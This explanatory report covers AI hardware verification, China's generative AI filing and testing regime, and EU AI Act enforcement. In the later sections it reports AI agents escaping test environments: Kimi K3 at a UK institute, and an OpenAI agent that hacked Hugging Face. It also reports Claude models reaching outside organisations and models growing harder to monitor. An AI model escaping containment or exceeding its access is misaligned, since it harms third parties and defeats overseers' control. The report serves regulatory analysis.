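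If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Mainland China begins more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. It is probably much closer than the limit, because light moves about a third more slowly through optical fibre, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. An answer after 20 milliseconds would give a limit of 3,000 kilometres, which includes part of southern China, but the chip could still be in Singapore on a slow connection. Timing the answers to servers in several places narrows down where the chip could be.

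The method is cheap. Ansari cites the researchers Brass and Aarne, who estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years and say that the H100 already has a secure area that could handle the signing.

Even an accurate location report leaves out most of what a regulator of AI models would want to know, including who is using the chip, whether they are using it for training, and how many operations it has performed. A customer in Beijing may be using a chip in Malaysia, which is why the November rule depends on who rents the computing power. A chip that fails to respond may be in the wrong country, or it may be broken or switched off.

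### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, soon after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over Nvidia chips sent to China, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

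The committee's text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has diverted exported chips. The department can choose software, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The text does not make location verification mandatory, although Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes it that way. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill compels neither location tracking nor remote shut-off, and that the department may waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, which is a fair criticism of a bill against smuggling.

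The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed on 3 December to its inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. If it does, and the final text keeps the one-year deadline, the Commerce Department will have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

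### Nvidia, China and the question of back doors

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm Foster's account.

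On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which Eastland reports can track the location of chips for US government audits. Nvidia was under heavy pressure at the time. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a scandal involving its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer suspected of helping restricted chips reach China. Whatever Nvidia's motive, it is hard to call location tracking infeasible now that the largest maker of AI chips has decided to require software that can do it.

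Nvidia also objected that building back doors or kill switches into chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology, as its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog in August 2025. He did not object to monitoring software that customers knew about and agreed to. Fleet Intelligence fits that description less well now that some customers must accept it.

Reber wrote this days after China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no evidence of one.

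Supporters of the bill answer that smuggling is the greater danger. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, argues that China's AI industry depends heavily on American technology and illicit purchases. Supporters can also point out that a location check doesn't have to include a way to switch the chip off. But Ansari describes proposals for "region locking", which would disable a chip if nobody could verify its location. A foreign buyer therefore has reason to worry that a later software update might add a way to disable the chip, even if the chip only reports a distance today.

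### Which hardware measures are ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 measures for governing AI hardware, relying on published research and taking the more cautious view where researchers disagreed. The table gives the ratings that matter most for reporting and verification. "Near-term" means a measure needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

| Measure | What it offers | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
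| Cloud billing and usage records | Number of chips, type and hours | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Signs of a large cluster, but not what it is doing | Usable now |
| On-site inspection | A check of the chips actually present | Usable now |
| Customer identity checks | Who is renting | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | A limit on the chip's distance from a server | Near-term |
| Chip registry | A record of each chip from factory to disposal | Near-term |
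| Tamper-resistant metering on the chip | A count of operations performed | Needs new hardware |
| Off-switches built into the chip | A way to stop a chip that has no valid licence | Needs new hardware |
| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | A block on training until all parties sign | Speculative |

Nvidia's announcement suggests that software location checks are further along than their April rating indicated. Metering would test a developer's compute figure most directly, but it is still years away. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia built the counters for debugging, not to provide evidence to regulators. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions of on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. If chip makers had started in April 2026, governments could begin to rely on the meters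 sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

Until then, a government that doubts a developer's figure can check it against cloud bills, electricity use and on-site inspections. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud bill, so only the other two checks are available.

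## China's filing and testing before public release

A company that wants to offer a chatbot or an image generator to the Chinese public must first file it with the government, and officials can test it before they accept the filing. This applies however small the model, as China doesn't use training compute to decide which AI services to examine before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the system and had accepted 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

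### The rules from 2022 to 2026

In March 2022, CAC opened a registry for recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts, videos or products that an app shows each user. A company had to file its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and an assessment of its own system. The filing was due within ten working days after launch, so CAC couldn't hold up a launch by delaying the paperwork. Later that year, rules on "deep synthesis", a term that largely overlaps with generative AI, imposed the same requirement.

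In July 2023, several Chinese ministries issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 17 requires providers of certain generative services to carry out a security assessment and to file under the 2022 rules, so the written requirements changed little. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous account by Bit Wise based on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, reports that in practice CAC built a second and much harder procedure alongside the old registry. One of the lawyers said that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later".

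Both procedures were still in use in 2026. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement, under which a generative product needs an algorithm filing with the central CAC and a separate generative AI filing through the provincial office.

The government has since added rules for particular products. In April 2026, CAC and four other departments issued measures on AI services that imitate human companions, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). The measures took effect in July. China still has no comprehensive AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), so the filing system is based on ministerial measures and technical standards.

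### How a filing works

The filing and testing requirements apply to services offered to the public in mainland China that have "public opinion attributes" or "the capacity for social mobilisation". In practice, this covers all ordinary chatbots and image generators. The Interim Measures exempt research and products that a company uses internally or sells only to other businesses. The boundary is vague, and industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials sometimes apply the requirements to products meant only for business customers.

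A company usually starts with the algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. For the generative AI filing, it prepares five attachments: a report on its own safety assessment, the user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts for the provincial office so that officials can prompt the model before its public release. If they dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and tries again, sometimes several times.

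Bit Wise's sources disagreed about who does the testing. Some lawyers believed provincial offices test the models themselves, others believed the offices only forward the documents to Beijing, and some had heard that CAC pays outside agencies to run the tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that CAC had its own testing team. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the team "came to our office and sat in our conference room", according to extracts in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*.

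Once the national office accepts a filing, CAC adds the service to a public list. The company must then show the model's name and filing number prominently in the product or on its details page. Officials stay in touch with the company after launch, much as they do with social media platforms.

Developers follow a simpler process if their app only calls a model that has already completed a filing. They register with the local office, and the national office isn't involved. This saves officials from testing the same model hundreds of times, but they may also look less closely at the app itself, even though a developer can change a model's answers a good deal through the instructions the app gives it.

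Scholars have disagreed about whether China's filing process amounts to registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who had seen many companies merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until the model satisfied them. Sheehan's description fits the evidence on the full filing better, since officials can keep a service offline for as long as they like, while Zhang's fits the lighter route. The EU's AI Office can also evaluate models, but a company in Europe doesn't have to wait for approval before releasing one.

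Companies comply because they want to reach Chinese users. The big app stores check for a filing before they list a generative AI app, according to *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a guide by the law firm Zhong Lun. Foreign companies also have to choose between filing and giving up Chinese users. AppInChina, which sells help with filings, lists Apple Intelligence in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* as one of seven on-device services that CAC announced in July 2026. Public services can't be kept secret, so CAC can find out who should have filed much more easily than a regulator that relies on compute reports.

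### The national standard

Companies use a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, for the safety assessment. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and it took effect on 1 November 2025. It developed from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, and its test methods are in an appendix "for reference", but a company that needs CAC's approval has little reason to devise a different test. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard, along with universities and state bodies, including a police research institute.

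The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
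| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The company writes its own test questions. It must keep at least 2,000 in its main bank and update them every month. Testers draw at least 1,000 at random and have people check the answers, then draw at least 1,000 for software to check. Both times, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. This pass mark applies to the model's unfiltered answers, so a company can't meet it by adding a keyword filter.

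A chatbot could do very well on this test by refusing every question, because a refusal normally contains nothing forbidden. The standard therefore also tests refusals, using two more banks of at least 500 questions each. Testers draw at least 300 questions from a bank that the model should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. They also draw at least 300 from a bank that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, customs and heroes, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those.

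The standard also covers training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 items of the filtered data, at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it weekly. The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the government can enforce the stricter provisions when Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

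### What a passing score allows

Take a company with the smallest main bank that the standard permits, 2,000 questions. The minimums for the 31 risks account for a little over half of them:

(17 × 50) + (14 × 20) = 1,130

The company can choose the topics of the other 870 questions. Suppose it puts them all into the first two groups. Testers draw 1,000 questions, and the model passes if at least 900 of its answers are acceptable. With a sample this large, the score will usually be within about 1.3 percentage points of what the model would get on the whole bank.

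The mix of questions matters more. The seven risks to other people's rights have 140 questions between them, or 7 per cent of the bank, so the sample will contain about 70. If the model answers all 70 unacceptably and makes no other mistakes, its score is:

(1,000 − 70) ÷ 1,000 = 93 per cent

China's testing standard sets one overall pass mark and no minimum for each risk, so political and moral content counts for far more than privacy. A model can pass even if it defames people and reveals personal information whenever the test gives it the chance. But a model that failed every "core socialist values" question would score no more than about 80 per cent and fail, because that group has at least 400 questions, a fifth of the bank.

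The refusal tests have a similar gap. A model must refuse at least 285 of 300 sampled questions that it should refuse, and may refuse at most 15 of 300 sampled questions that it should answer. But only 20 of the 500 questions in the bank of those it should answer need to be about China's political system. A model that refused all 20 and answered the rest would refuse about 4 per cent of the bank and would usually pass.

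A company that passes its own test may still not get CAC's approval, because officials use their own unpublished questions. People involved told the Financial Times that many of the questions were about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. The insiders Bit Wise interviewed all agreed that controlling content was the top priority.

### How many services have filed

The list had 64 services in December 2023 and 188 in August 2024, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). It has grown quickly since then. The later totals in the table come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, China Daily (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), CAC's own notice of November 2026, and two reports by the business news outlet Yicai, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*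 (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| End of | Services with a full filing | Apps registered by the lighter route |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| August 2025 | 538 | – |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Full filings have settled at a little over 120 every two months. Registrations rose from 68 in May and June 2026 to 224 in September and October, so most newcomers now build on another developer's filed model.

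CAC publishes only the filings it accepts, so the table can't show how many companies gave up or are still waiting. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, and developers had successfully filed about 45 per cent of them. CAC hadn't necessarily rejected the others, since academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again.

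Many AI products also break the rules. By July 2026 CAC had taken action against more than 14,000 of them in the first phase of a clean-up campaign, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The campaign also covered illegal content, so these products were not necessarily all unfiled. But if even a fifth were, those alone would outnumber all the services and apps on CAC's lists.

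### How developers responded

The Hangzhou company waited months for approval. It failed the first review without a clear explanation, asked other companies what they had done, and passed the second time. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," its employee told the Financial Times. The process seems to have become faster since. CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised in August 2024 to streamline it. In February 2026, Beijing officials said one-on-one guidance had cut the city's average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This is the officials' own figure and covers only Beijing, which has more filed models than any other city and whose local office has had the most practice.

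Developers also filter heavily. The Financial Times found that most Chinese chatbots rejected questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989, and that some companies had their models refuse anything about Xi. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three leading chatbots, none of which gave any information about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in detention. It is harder to prove that the filing test caused these refusals, since Chinese companies censored political content long before it existed. But filtering at least helps companies pass, because they have to give CAC their lists of blocked keywords, and a model can refuse every question on one narrow subject with little risk of exceeding the 5 per cent limit.

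The filter doesn't always apply when a model is used outside its domestic platform. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* compared four Chinese chatbots' answers on their domestic platforms with their answers on Hugging Face, where models are less censored. A filing covers a service in China, and someone abroad who downloads the weights isn't using that service.

The 955 registrations show that many developers build on filed models, but they don't show why. Avoiding a full filing is an obvious attraction, though most small companies couldn't afford to train a competitive model anyway.

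There is less evidence for two other responses. Bit Wise suggested in 2024 that companies might concentrate on business customers, or launch abroad while they waited for approval at home. Both make commercial sense, but Bit Wise named no company that had done either because of the filing rules. Launching abroad has since become harder for the most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce began to require companies to register exports of certain AI technologies in advance. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that running a covered model overseas would count as an export under the ministry's draft export controls.

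### Cyberattacks and loss of control

The 31 risks concern what a model writes. An answer that explained how to break into a network might count as content that the law prohibits, but the test doesn't measure whether the model could break in by itself. The standard also requires companies to look for back doors in their models and to watch for malicious input. Those measures protect the model from attackers but do little to prevent harm that the model itself could cause.

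In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Moonshot has services on CAC's list. The standard's tests couldn't have revealed this ability, because they consist of questions and include no tasks for the model to carry out on a computer.

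Chinese regulators have been writing about loss of control over AI since 2024. A safety framework published that September under CAC's guidance warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. An expanded version a year later made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. In guidelines on AI agents issued in May 2026, CAC and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China's standards also allow developers to hire outside assessors, but passing the filing test does not yet depend on any of these measures.

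A new safety benchmark may not fill the gap either. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had started to build one for large models, to address risks such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

The draft export controls are the most specific about dangerous abilities. They would ban the export of AI that is highly successful at producing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping from test environments or copying itself, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. A frontier model would need an export licence if it had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, or ranked in the top ten of a recognised leaderboard. The leaderboard criterion could cover a capable model that fell below the compute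 threshold. But the controls would apply only to exports, so a model too dangerous to send abroad could still be on sale in China if CAC had accepted its filing. Officials would also need tests of hacking and self-copying to enforce the ban, which the filing standard doesn't contain.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have already made their recent models weaker at cyberattacks and better at cyber defence. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its newest flagship model. The proposed export ban probably had some influence, but the companies had other reasons to act. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would soon be able to do real harm, first through cyberattacks and then in biology.

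On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced that China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and on safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle. Developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*. Companies would get transition periods, and regulators would set up sandboxes where companies could experiment under looser rules. These were still plans in early December. If the standards cover development, they could apply to a model that a company trains and uses only in-house, which the filing system misses because the model isn't offered to the public.

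## The European Union's notification, evaluation and incident duties

The European Union's AI Act lets a company release a very capable model without permission, but requires it to notify the European Commission about the model, test it, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025 and apply to what the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal demands for information later that month.

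### Notifying the Commission

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under *Article 52*, published on the European Commission's website, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will, whichever comes first. Companies budget for compute before they train, so the two weeks will normally start before the model crosses the threshold. If a company approves a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March and expects to finish in July, it must notify the Commission by 15 March. A quarterly schedule like the one BIS proposed in 2024 would have given it until 15 April.

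When it notifies the Commission, the company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The company has to prove this, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps its classification.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered users, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months if it has new reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission refuses, the company must wait another six months before asking again.

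Compute is a weak measure of capability, and designation partly makes up for this. The Commission is reviewing the 10^25 threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Until it decides, it can designate a capable model trained with less compute. But nobody has to notify the Commission of such a model, so the AI Office must first find out that it exists.

### Testing, security and incident reports

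A company whose model has systemic risk must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must also assess and reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on, according to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the Commission counts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks.

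The Act's wording is general. It calls for state-of-the-art evaluation but lists no tests and sets no pass mark, unlike China's filing standard, which lists 31 risks and sets minimum numbers of questions. It defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The company must report such an incident "without undue delay", which sets no specific deadline.

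### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these general duties into specific ones. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models have systemic risk.

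Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory can cite the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies must show the AI Office that their own methods satisfy the same duties. The Code offers less protection than an official European standard would. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity. The AI Office can therefore still find a signatory in breach. The Commission must then take the company's commitments under the Code into account when setting the fine.

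Under the safety chapter, a company writes a safety framework, decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and sends the AI Office a report on each model by the time it releases it. The chapter also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
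| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Companies have longer to report a death than a breach, presumably because a breach can spread before the authorities hear of it. If the incident is still unresolved after the first report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. All four deadlines for the first report run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models poorly can learn of incidents late, or never, and still meet every deadline.

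Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral, but no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts of the Act and the Code were harmful to innovation.

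Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Code does contain details that the Act lacks, such as deadlines in days, but these reduce uncertainty, and Meta has the same legal duties without them. Meta's complaint makes more sense as an objection to giving the AI Office a checklist to hold Meta to.

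It is hard to tell whether signing the Code made companies safer. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all involved in hacking incidents in the summer of 2026. Only two of the three companies had signed the Code.

### The Commission's enforcement powers

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and company staff discuss how the company assesses and reduces risk. It held these dialogues throughout the year before its formal powers began, and it uses those powers when dialogue is not enough.

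The mildest formal power is a request for information. The European Commission's text of *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The scientific panel can also prompt an evaluation by warning of a risk. A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can ask for at least as much access as the company's own employees have.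 It can also tell the company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, because the company could otherwise see the test questions and train the next version of the model to answer them.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the company or any of its competitors in at least the previous 12 months. This protects the evaluation from bias, but it may rule out some of the best candidates, since evaluators often gain their experience by testing models for developers.

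After an evaluation, the Commission can require the company to reduce a risk that has caused "serious and substantiated concern", according to the European Commission's text of *Article 93*. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the company withdraw or recall it. Article 93 lets the Commission order a company to comply with the duties that apply to every general-purpose model, such as documentation, but oddly does not mention the systemic-risk duties alongside them. The Commission may therefore have to evaluate a model before it can make the company fix poor safety testing, although it could fine the company for the breach without an evaluation.

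The Commission can use these powers out of order. In an emergency, it can impose interim measures before opening formal proceedings if there is prima facie evidence of a breach. The measures named in the regulation include keeping a model off the market, so the Commission can stop a release it considers dangerous if it finds out before the model is released.

### How large a fine can be

The European Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation, or disobeys an order to act. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

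For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, the percentage gives a small figure:

0.03 × €20 million = €600,000

The maximum is therefore €15 million, or three quarters of everything the start-up earned in the year. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the percentage is what counts:

0.03 × €50 billion = €1.5 billion

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, smaller companies face a larger maximum fine relative to their turnover. Elsewhere, the AI Act caps fines on small firms at the lower of two figures, but Article 101 has no such rule. The Commission must still keep each fine proportionate, so a start-up that submits a document late is unlikely to be fined enough to bankrupt it.

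Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

An order to stop offering a model could cost more than a fine, as Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam pointed out in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. He expected corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year. A company with €50 billion in turnover that earns a fifth of it in Europe would lose €1.5 billion in about eight weeks if an order halted its sales there.

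### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Borak reported on 26 August that the Office had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, so the date of 29 August given in an article on the legal site Mondaq must be wrong.

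In one set of requests, on safety and security, the Commission asked how companies protect their models from physical, human and AI-related threats, whether independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how the companies monitor use after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The Commission asked them to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright law. According to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish such a summary on a common template, which covers the main data collections used in training.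 Copyright holders can use the summary to find out whether a developer may have trained on their work.

A year after the duty began, more than 30 summaries were missing, a poor result for a form that the Commission designed to be easy. Some of the companies may have had an excuse, since the Act gives them until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, but their silence in the dialogues is harder to excuse. Missing summaries were also the easiest breach for the AI Office to detect, because outsiders can check whether a company has published a summary but not how it guards its weights.

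Article 91 obliges providers of general-purpose models to supply the information that the AI Office requests, and Article 101 allows a fine if they don't. This applies even though the AI Office headed its letters "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, the "simple" requests that companies don't have to answer are those about certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative but concludes that the grace period is over. The requests show that the Office now expects companies to have classified their models, prepared their documents, appointed an EU representative and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

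### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Claude models gained access to three outside organisations during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials who confirmed this did not say when the companies had first learned of the incidents, so it is unclear whether either company met the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

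The companies also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The August letters covered the same subjects, so Euronews had probably identified two of their recipients.

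Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office sent the requests on the advice of its scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, more than six weeks after the August letters. If the panel did recommend the requests, either it did so before that meeting or the AI Office sent more requests in October.

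In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. It was still asking for the number of incidents three months after its first requests, so it evidently did not have a complete count that it trusted.

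By early December the Commission had not announced any finding, fine or restriction against either company. On 1 December, Virkkunen said that providers may not develop, sell or use a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, and that the Commission would use its powers in full, according to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026).

Any penalty for these incidents would probably end up in court, because lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both companies were testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission does not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

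The Act's text gives the Commission some support. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent attacking a real company's servers is no longer in a laboratory. The Act also requires companies to address risks that come from *developing* a model with systemic risk, and that duty would mean little if nothing before release counted. The lawyers can reply that real-world testing normally means a planned trial, and that an accident during a laboratory test doesn't become one. If a court agreed, the Act would barely apply to a type of incident that frontier developers have now had several times.

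### Reliance on companies' own accounts

Most of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from the company that built it. The company calculates its own compute, designs and runs most of the tests, and decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. Under the Code, it also writes the criteria for how much risk is acceptable, although it must justify them. Virkkunen's rule that a company may not proceed with an unacceptable risk therefore depends initially on what the company considers unacceptable.

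In November 2026, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, criticised this arrangement in an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. They wrote that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' self-declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as compute use and evaluation results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, where necessary, removal from the market.

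The Commission had already accepted part of this criticism. In September it said it would not rely only on what providers told it and was building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to the trade site etailment, which cites the German news service Heise. It also said it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about the plan. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

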